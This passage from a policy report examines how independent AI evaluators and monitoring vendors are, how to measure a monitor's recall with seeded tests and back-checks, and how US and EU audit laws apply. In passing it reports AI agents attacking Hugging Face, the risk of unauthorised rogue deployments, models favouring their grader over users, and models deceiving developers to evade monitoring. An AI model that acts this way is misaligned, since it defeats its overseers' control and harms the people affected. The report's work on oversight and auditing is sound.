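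Meta's rivals began moving away from Scale AI without waiting to see whether Meta would misuse its connection to the company, because they feared that Scale's work would reveal their research plans. Within days of the deal, The Star's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) reported that Google planned to leave, Microsoft was backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking for a way out. OpenAI is a less clear example. It was also phasing out Scale, but it told Fortune, for *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), that it had started before the deal.

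These departures show that clients will leave a supplier that loses its independence if that loss threatens them. Google had good reason to avoid a supplier close to Meta, but it would have no such reason to leave an evaluator that had become too friendly to Google.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a firm whose software helps businesses look for weaknesses in AI systems, including agents that leak data or break rules (OpenAI, 2026). The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions, and OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. According to the announcement, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Once the deal closed, a business that used them to compare OpenAI's agents with a competitor's would be relying on a test that OpenAI owned.

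Built-in testing could still make the agents safer, because developers would find faults earlier. OpenAI also promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software, and anyone can inspect open code for tests that favor one company. But a customer who wants an outside opinion would need to get it from someone else.

Promptfoo was also small. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* put its reported value at $86 million in July 2025, less than 1% of what Meta paid for its share of Scale. A leading AI company could afford to buy many firms of that size. Founders who hope to sell have a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on ownership would not remove that hope.

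### Could someone more independent do the work?

Evaluators with ties to AI companies can argue that few other people are able to do the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Many such experts work or have worked for AI companies, or have friends who do.

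The same organizations and people keep appearing in this field. OpenAI's embedded assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR also works inside Anthropic, whose other evaluators are SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's mission director, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, as did two of Apollo's advisers. Reviewers who share training, friends and funders may also share assumptions, although there is nothing improper about these ties.

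| Organization | What it receives from AI companies | Another tie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Sells a monitor for AI companies' coding agents |
| METR | Access and free credits | Staff have friends at AI companies |
| AVERI | Free credits, but no cash | Six AI companies supply the credits |
| Accenture | Fees from OpenAI for moderation and customer support | Evaluates OpenAI's competitor Anthropic |

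Accenture is large, so it probably depends less on any single AI company than a small evaluator does. But it earns money from a competitor of the company it evaluates, which could make Anthropic doubt a harsh report and OpenAI's critics doubt a favorable one. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than the operational part. METR says AI companies give it tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

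Evaluators also have some bargaining power because there are few of them. If OpenAI dismissed Apollo and METR over unwelcome findings, it would struggle to find credible replacements. But it could decide to do without outside evaluators, while an evaluator that lost OpenAI's cooperation would lose a large part of what it exists to study.

The evaluators also argue that they need companies' cooperation to learn anything useful. Chiodo agrees that documents are not enough and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he warns that embedded auditors will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A sensible compromise would be to have embedded auditors gather the evidence and colleagues who have never worked at the company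 write the conclusions. Those colleagues would know less about the context, but they would have no friendships with the staff that made criticism harder.

So far OpenAI, at least, has offered less access than it promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the company's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged. Transluce, for example, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six weeks may be long enough to judge those tests, but not to judge how the company behaves over a year.

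The best defense of these organizations is that they have published unfavorable findings. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning ones that run without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR thanked them for giving it more editorial independence than evaluators had been given before. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after publication, which makes the warning hard to dismiss as exaggerated. Apollo's joint research with OpenAI also found that, as training by reward went on, models could increasingly favor what their grader wanted over what users had asked for.

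Such reports are evidence of honesty, but they cover only what the evaluators and companies agreed to publish. General warnings about AI are easier to publish than criticism of a client, because AI companies' leaders give similar warnings and public concern brings evaluators more work. An evaluator would show more independence by saying that a particular company broke a promise or has weaker safeguards than its competitors. Meinke's complaint about OpenAI comes close to that.

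No AI evaluator is publicly documented to have changed a substantive finding to please an AI company. The closest example is METR's changes of tone and emphasis, which METR itself disclosed. The lack of documented cases is some evidence of independence, but the field is young and its drafts are private, so an outsider would struggle to find a change like the one PwC made for its bank client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI still lack key features that are standard in more established industries.

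Changing who pays evaluators would help with part of the problem. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding for auditing on a larger scale, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). As in Gujarat, pooled funding would stop one company from withholding an evaluator's fee. It would also have to cover computing, or an evaluator in METR's position would still need free credits from the company it was investigating. Even then, that company could still decide which records to hand over.

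## How can anyone tell whether a monitor works?

An independent monitor may report everything it finds and still miss most of the harm. A client can check for missed harm by planting known cases, by searching the conversations the monitor let through, or by having other people judge the same cases. A bad monitor can pass any of these checks if the client runs the check carelessly.

### Planting known cases

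A *seeded test* places known harmful or harmless cases among real ones to see which the monitor flags. The client can estimate recall from the harmful seeds and the false-alarm rate from the harmless ones. If a monitor flags 93 of 100 harmful seeds, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 86% to 97%. If it flags 930 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 91% and 94%. If one vendor catches 93 of 100 harmful seeds and another catches 88, the client can't be confident that the first is better.

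Seeding takes little work because nobody has to search for real harm. To measure a recall of about 93% as precisely from real conversations, reviewers would need a random sample containing about 100 harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, they would have to read about a million. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), who study document searches in lawsuits, give a higher figure of roughly 385 relevant documents for a margin of five percentage points, which is enough whatever the recall is.

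The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory that mostly serves the city's police, has run seeded tests since 2015. Its quality staff invent suspects, buy blood with a known alcohol content or leave their own fingerprints on tools, then send the evidence in through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognized 51 as tests. They recognized some because the forms were too neat for a police officer to have filled in, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who spotted a test and explained how they knew, and used the explanations to make later tests more realistic.

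Recognizing a test matters because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. The figure of 51 is probably a minimum, since it includes only the tests that analysts reported recognizing.

The results also depend on how the tester scores uncertain answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found no false match and no false exclusion in 51 of Houston's disguised firearms cases. But examiners called 31% of same-gun comparisons and 74% of different-gun comparisons inconclusive, and the laboratory accepted these answers. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so "inconclusive" may often have been right. A client should decide before a test whether a monitor passes if it marks a planted threat "unclear" or puts it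 at the bottom of the queue.

Seeds that are unlike real harm cause a bigger problem, because the confidence interval accounts for chance but not for seeds that are too easy. If every seed is a blunt threat in English, a score of 93% is weak evidence that the monitor would catch users who write in another language or whose plans emerge over several weeks. A client can make better seeds from confirmed past cases with the personal details changed, much as Houston reused drugs that the police were about to destroy. But somebody noticed all of those cases, so they can't represent the kinds of harm that everyone has missed.

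### Searching what the monitor let through

A back-check can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant as a test. In Gujarat, back-checkers repeated the auditors' measurements. For an AI monitor, reviewers can read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

A monitor may still be missing cases when a random review of its unflagged conversations finds none. If a share r of unflagged conversations are missed cases, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so finding none in n reviews gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for trials that found no cases of a side effect. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no missed case.

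Such low rates matter when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a monitor caught 93 of the 100 harmful sessions among a million and left about 990,000 sessions unflagged. Suppose the client knows about the 93 but not about the seven it missed, and a back-check finds nothing:

| Unflagged sessions reviewed | Upper bound on the rate of missed cases | Missed cases there could still be | Lowest recall this allows |
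|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 48% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |

Finding no missed cases in a review of 3,000 sessions can't rule out that the monitor misses nine in ten harmful sessions. Even 300,000 reviews might not be enough. If 990,000 sessions include seven missed cases, a sample of 300,000 would contain about two on average, and finding two raises the upper bound on the rate of missed cases to about 2 in 100,000 sessions. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every missed case they read, and the bound doubles if they recognize only half.

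The flags need checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for specialists in electronic legal evidence, warns that sampling only the rejected documents can overstate recall. If the client in the example knew of the seven misses but assumed all 10,092 flags were real cases, it would calculate recall as 99.9% instead of 93%.

A moderator in Phoenix might judge 400 posts a day. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would take one person about three years, and a long chat takes more time than a post. Facebook has had the same difficulty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) report that after software had removed or flagged the obvious violations, only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 of the remaining items broke certain policies. Facebook could get only about 1,000 items labeled per policy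 each day. On many days the labelers found no violations of a policy, so the company reported an upper bound. Meta's *Prevalence*, updated in March 2025, still gave only upper limits for the rarest violations. Meta's measurements also leave out private messages, which resemble chatbot conversations more than public posts do.

### Sampling by risk

Reviewers find more missed cases if they concentrate on risky conversations. A program gives each conversation a risk score, and a higher score raises its chance of selection. To keep this uneven selection from skewing the estimate, the client gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected, so a case with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as a thousand.

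Pinterest samples posts this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the same number of labels, sampling by both views and risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

The method works only if every conversation has some chance of being selected and the client knows that chance. It saves money only if the scores are related to real harm. Dobi and colleagues explain that worse scores tend to make the estimate less precise rather than biased. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that this kind of sampling is efficient when errors are rare and the scores are reliable. The scores should not come only from the monitor under test, because it probably rated the cases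 it missed as safe.

Suppose the client can review 20,000 sessions. Its reviewers read the 10,000 unflagged sessions that the program rated riskiest and a random 10,000 of the other 980,000. If five of the seven missed cases are in the risky group, the reviewers will find all five, while a random sample of 20,000 would probably find none. But even if they find nothing in the other 10,000, there could still be up to about 290 missed cases among the sessions rated safer. Sampling by risk therefore helps the client find mistakes and learn from them, but it is a poor way to prove that few remain. To lower that limit of 290, the client has to assume something about how risk scores relate to harm. Facebook's simpler method, for example, treated items with similar scores as equally likely to break a rule.

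AI can also make review cheaper. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about as accurate. But a model that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions would flag about 300 of them in a review of 300,000 sessions, along with perhaps two harmful ones. People can check the flagged sessions, but they won't see the harmful ones that the model missed.

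### When reviewers disagree

In independent re-labeling, other people judge a sample of the vendor's cases without seeing its verdicts. Scurich and Albright (2026) argue in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that examiners who know a colleague's conclusion tend to reinforce it. At a laboratory in Houston, the second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes. When the laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases, the two examiners initially disagreed in eight. They settled all eight by discussion, but that doesn't show whether the examiner who changed position was convinced or just gave in.

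Some disagreements come from an ambiguous rule rather than careless work, and labeling more posts does not fix the rule. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and shifts in the topics people post about change Pinterest's daily figures more than sampling error does.

Suppose a vendor and its client disagree about 30 of 200 sampled chats, which gives the vendor a quality score of 85%. Two outside reviewers, working separately, then apply the client's written rule to those 30:

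| Outside reviewers' verdicts | Chats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the client | 12 | The vendor made a mistake |
| Both agree with the vendor | 8 | The client's checkers made a mistake or follow an unwritten rule |
| They disagree with each other | 10 | The rule is unclear or the case is hard |

In this invented example, the quality score counts 30 errors against the vendor, but the vendor appears to have made only 12 of them. Replacing the vendor would not fix the other 18.

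When Meta checks samples of its enforcement decisions, it may have two people label each item and a third settle any disagreement. A client using this method should also record how often the first two disagree, since that shows where the rule needs rewriting.

The client can also ask the outside reviewers whether a conversation could lead to someone getting hurt, whether or not it breaks the rule. If they often answer yes about conversations that the rule allows, the rule may need changing.

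### When two monitors miss the same things

A second monitor adds little if it misses what the first one missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a paper first posted in September, give a formula for the chance that both miss a fault:

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB)).

A second monitor helps less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If each monitor misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both, so the second catches 90% of what the first missed. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and the second catches only 45% of what the first missed. If they always miss the same faults, the second catches none of them.

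Adding more monitors doesn't solve this. If the errors of every pair of monitors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of monitors is worth less than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI models judging the same 1,000 items were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

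A client might buy its second monitor from another company to avoid shared errors, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. The newer result is more relevant to monitoring because it concerns models that judge other models' output. Using a different kind of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions tended to err on the same cases, though some of those apparent errors may have been cases on which the human raters disagreed.

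People may be a better second check. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from separate research and forecasting isn't monitoring.

A client can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by giving both the same seeds. When each misses 100 of 1,000, they should have about ten misses in common if their errors are independent, and about 55 if the correlation is 0.5. Without known answers, the client can look for contradictions. If two models both give inconsistent answers to the same pair of questions, each has made at least one mistake. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this gives only a minimum for shared error, because models that share a consistent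 mistake never contradict themselves.

### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
| What does the auditor share with the system? | The same AI model, tools and hosting | No AI components, and it gets its data by a separate route |
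| Where does the evidence come from? | The agent's own account | Records made in protected hardware that can prove which software ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a vendor paid by the company it monitors can get no more than 2, and a regulator's auditor gets 0 if it relies on the agent's own account. METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack would probably get no more than 1 for shared components, because it used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents.

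The paper's claims have different kinds of support. The formula for joint misses follows from the definition of correlation. The result for the nine judges is a measurement from other research, in which the judges were not auditing anything. The scales, the lowest-grade rule and the suggested minimum grades for risky systems are proposals.

The performance figures are calculated from assumed values. In the model, an internal audit that uses a second agent from the same model family finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. An outside audit with different AI components and protected records reaches at least 77.3% for every type of fault considered. The 5.9% figure assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Varying those two assumptions within a plausible range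 gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. No one has measured how many misses shared components cause in real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to find out by planting faults in test agents.

The model suggests that paying for different AI components and protected records can matter more than paying for an outside firm. For the type of fault each handles worst, an in-house team with both finds and reports 51.6% of faults, while an outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family finds and reports 8.9%. The evidence from Gujarat, where control over the auditor mattered a great deal, is consistent with this, because the pollution auditors there shared no AI model with the plants. But the model ignores false alarms and anything human auditors find for themselves, so it can't settle which option is better. A buyer should also ask for all three grades, because a single overall grade can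 mislead. The in-house team is graded 1 overall, yet it outperforms an audit graded 2 on every scale, which finds and reports 45.8%.

### Who should hold the test cases and the logs?

A vendor that holds the test cases can tune its monitor to them, even without meaning to cheat. The client can hold them, but an AI company might include few cases in which its own model does the harm, so an outside evaluator could write those. At a laboratory in Houston, a quality division separate from the analysts prepares the test cases and reports directly to senior management. This keeps the answers from the analysts, though the laboratory is still testing itself.

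Paying an outside test maker can bring back the conflict of interest. Collaborative Testing Services sells declared tests to crime laboratories, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier, according to Scurich and Albright. Error rates on its firearms tests are generally 1% or less. On a bullet test in 2023, examiners wrongly reported a match in about 19% of the harder comparisons. A test maker whose customers want to pass has a reason to avoid results like that, so the vendor being tested should not choose or pay the test maker.

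Whoever controls the planted test cases must also keep them from causing harm. Houston kept its test fingerprints out of state and federal databases and warned the officers whose names it had used. An AI company would need someone outside the review team who can step in before anyone reports a planted threat to the police.

It is harder to decide who should keep the raw logs. The AI company normally has them and could alter or delete records that embarrass it, but giving an outsider full copies creates another place they could leak from. One compromise, which follows from Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 2 for evidence, is for the company to keep the logs and regularly give an outside witness a digital fingerprint of them. If anyone later changes a record, the logs will no longer match the fingerprint, so the witness can help expose tampering without reading any conversations.

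A fingerprint can't show that the log was complete to begin with. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification firm, Certisyn, that had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 web addresses in its register because its copies might have been cut short. Those copies could still have had valid fingerprints. Like a vendor's report, the log should therefore include a list of what it omits. The back-checker should also draw its own sample from the full list, because a company that chooses the sample can leave out awkward cases.

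### What more checking costs in privacy

Unlike a test with invented seeds, a back-check of 300,000 sessions exposes real users' conversations, nearly all from people who have done nothing wrong. In the example with seven missed cases, reviewers would open about 30 times as many sessions as the monitor flagged and find perhaps two harmful ones.

Checking a monitor also requires keeping records, but deleting chats quickly limits what can leak. Ghanem and Al-Bander recognize this tension and suggest keeping tamper-evident records only of what an audit relies on. That doesn't quite work for back-checks, because no one knows in advance which unflagged chats will matter. A company could instead pick a random sample as chats come in, keep only those for checking, and delete the rest on its usual schedule.

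Having an AI model read the sessions first would protect more privacy, because with the error rate assumed earlier, human reviewers would read about 300 sessions instead of 300,000. But the model might miss the same cases as the monitor, so the client would first need to test both on the same seeds.

How much checking is reasonable depends on what the records contain. A coding agent's logs may hold trade secrets, but they are usually less intimate than a chat about suicide, so a business can more easily justify a large random check of them. For personal chats, a client may do better to run frequent seeded tests and a smaller random check, and to publish the greater uncertainty that results from the smaller sample.

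## What do the new rules on AI auditors require, and do they cover monitoring vendors?

In 2026 American states began to write rules for outside checks on AI companies. Illinois required annual audits of the largest developers, and California passed two laws about who may carry out such audits. All three laws concern firms that examine an AI company's safeguards. Most monitoring vendors fall outside the rules for auditors because a vendor usually operates one of those safeguards, though an auditor may examine the vendor's work.

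### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to undergo an independent audit. These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. No other state requires an independent audit of this kind, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

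From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every year it must also hire a third party to audit whether it has complied. Because the audit partly checks whether the company kept its own promises, a company that promises little can pass more easily.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of what contract readers look for in chats does not qualify. A school shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would fall outside the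 definition, because a person carried it out with ordinary weapons. The definition covers the kind of conduct seen in an attack by unsupervised agents, like the one on Hugging Face, but such an attack would count only if it could meet the casualty or damage threshold.

The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may limit note-taking. The report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, and disclose how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

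The company makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow, which is more than OpenAI had to do when it removed passages from METR's report. But the officials who enforce the law have no general right to the full text, so a company that redacts too much might not get caught.

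A company that skips its audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit would probably harm the company more.

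### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates the people who sell certain audits, and SB 813 creates an official designation for auditors with proven expertise. Neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit.

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. An auditor must disclose its procedures, the standards it applies and any accreditation it holds, and must keep the documents behind its findings for at least ten years. Each report must state what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. If such a rule had applied to PwC's assessments of Facebook,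 readers would have known more about what PwC left out.

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself;
- evaluate its own work, including any system or control it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company;
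- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An individual auditor also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor can apply as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of a job can still influence the audit.

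An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the registry, or retaliate against those who do. This protects an employee who reports that the auditor hid a conflict of interest, but does not specifically protect one who reports that the AI company hid a danger, unless the auditor also broke the law in dealing with it.

The agency can remove a firm that breaks the rules from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, but a firm removed from the registry could not sell covered audits, which would be a heavy penalty for one that did little else.

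SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), goes beyond registration. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and whether it depends on the assessed company for its operations or management. A designated organization may charge market rates but may not accept pay that depends on its results. Each year it must report changes in its funding that could affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, such as for a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

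The criterion on operational dependence could be a problem for METR, which needed OpenAI's computing power to read the Hugging Face transcripts. The agency will have to decide whether free credits count as dependence, and whether it matters that METR had few other ways to do the work.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. Companies still have some reason to use it, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company had an audit that met a standard identified under the law. The audit does not settle the case. Under an earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified company had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That stronger protection would have given companies more reason to shop for a lenient certificate.

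Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), known as HB 797, ordered a study of whether the state should have a framework for verification organizations and perhaps license them. The report is due on November 1, 2026.

### Is a daily monitor an auditor?

California's two laws use the same words to define a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that a company needs to comply with state law.

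Suppose a state law required a chatbot company to have a procedure for helping suicidal users. The company hires one firm to read flagged chats and alert its crisis team, and another to check once a year whether the procedure works. The annual check is a covered audit. The firm that reads the chats doesn't have to register as an auditor, however many chats it reads, because it is carrying out the procedure and assesses users' messages rather than the company's controls.

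| Firm's work | Covered AI audit in California? |
|---|---|
| Reading flagged chats for an AI company | Probably not, because the firm judges conversations |
| Blocking a coding agent's dangerous actions for a business | Probably not, because the firm operates a control |
| Scanning students' accounts for a school | Probably not, because the firm judges what students write |
| Testing whether an AI company's monitoring works as state law requires | Yes |
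| Testing a model for deception before release | Unclear |

No court or agency has tested these readings of the definition. Which work is covered could also change. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises to monitor its own agents, that monitoring becomes a control it needs for compliance. Apollo Research's pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI might then count as covered audits, even if Apollo thought of them as research. The agency can issue regulations under AB 1405, and it could use them to specify that such work is covered.

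Under the definition in an earlier draft of SB 813, an auditor would have assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, an auditor assesses the company's controls instead. This change matters more for evaluators than for monitoring vendors. A test of whether a model lies to its developer would have fit the earlier definition fairly easily if state law required some minimum of safety. It fits the final definition only if the model's behavior is evidence about a control.

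In Illinois, too, a vendor that reads chats is not an auditor, because the audit examines a developer's compliance. But the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how the developer puts people in charge of its contractors' work. An auditor could reasonably ask to see a monitoring vendor's recall figures, its seeded tests and the scope of its contract. The vendor would then face an outside check that its client had not designed, provided the vendor's work bears on catastrophic risk.

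Vendors that fall outside the definition do not have to register, keep records for ten years or list what they left unexamined. AB 1405 also does not protect a moderator at such a vendor who believes that her firm hides missed cases. In Illinois, the whistleblower rules bind developers and protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. A vendor's reviewers may not count as the developer's employees, although more general whistleblower laws may help them. This gap is significant given the broad confidentiality agreements at Cognizant.

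### When a flag starts a legal clock

The Illinois law's incident-reporting rule could affect monitoring vendors directly. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

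A firm that monitors a developer's agents may well be the first to see such behavior, and its flag could give the developer the facts that start the 72-hour reporting period. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting might prefer a vague flag, such as "unusual agent activity, under review", which leaves room to argue about what it knew and when. The contract could require the vendor to say in each serious flag what the agent did and whether it appeared to evade monitoring.

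This law does not require the vendor to report incidents. The state must also let members of the public report them, so a vendor's employee could report that way, though a confidentiality agreement might forbid it. Illinois could have solved this problem by protecting contractors who make such reports.

### Firms that monitor and audit the same company

California's ban on self-review applies to vendors that want to become auditors. Accenture reviews flagged content for OpenAI, so it could not conduct a covered audit of that review process. If an AI company relied on Apollo Research's product Watcher to control its agents, Apollo could not audit that control. Either firm could still audit a different company, unless it had an interest that impaired its independence, which California also bans.

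Illinois has no such explicit rule. It bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but does not define the term. A moderation vendor with a large contract could audit its own client if the term covers only shares or loans, but almost no vendor could if it also covers valuable contracts. The law also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, which may bar auditors from reviewing their own work, as rules in other fields have long done.

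California's AB 1405 lets licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, including those for attestations. There is a good case for this, since accountants have detailed rules and a state board that can discipline them. But PwC's assessments of Facebook were also attestations, and they relied on managers' statements. An accountant's report on an AI company must still cover the subjects AB 1405 requires. Whether it relies on managers' statements will depend on the profession's standards and how thoroughly the accountant investigates.

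### How the European Union audits platforms

The European Union required audits of the largest online platforms and search engines before any American state required audits of AI. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the company's compliance with the Act, including how it handles illegal content and users' complaints, so the auditor may look at the work of outsourced moderators. As in Illinois, the moderation vendor does not become an auditor by doing that work.

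Article 37 restricts the auditor's other business more precisely than the American laws do. The audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell them in the 12 months after. It cannot audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Its opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform must explain within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justify not doing so.

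| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | Yes, large AI developers | No | No | Yes, the largest platforms and search engines |
| Limits on other ties | No financial interest in either direction | No interest that impairs independence; no self-review | No operational or management dependence | No related services for 12 months before or after |
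| Can pay depend on the result? | No | No explicit rule | No | No |
| Limit on repeat audits | None | None | None | Ten years in a row |
| Start | January 2028 | January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | In force |

A ten-year limit is lenient, given that Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest. The restriction on selling other services is probably more useful, because it removes income that a disappointed client could withdraw. If an AI company applied the same rule to its monitoring vendors, it could not buy moderation and an assessment of that moderation from the same firm.

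*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, would make the most demanding audits continuous rather than yearly, which would bring them closer to monitoring. An auditor that watched an AI company all year would need the same protection from client capture as any other long-serving monitor.

### The White House accord

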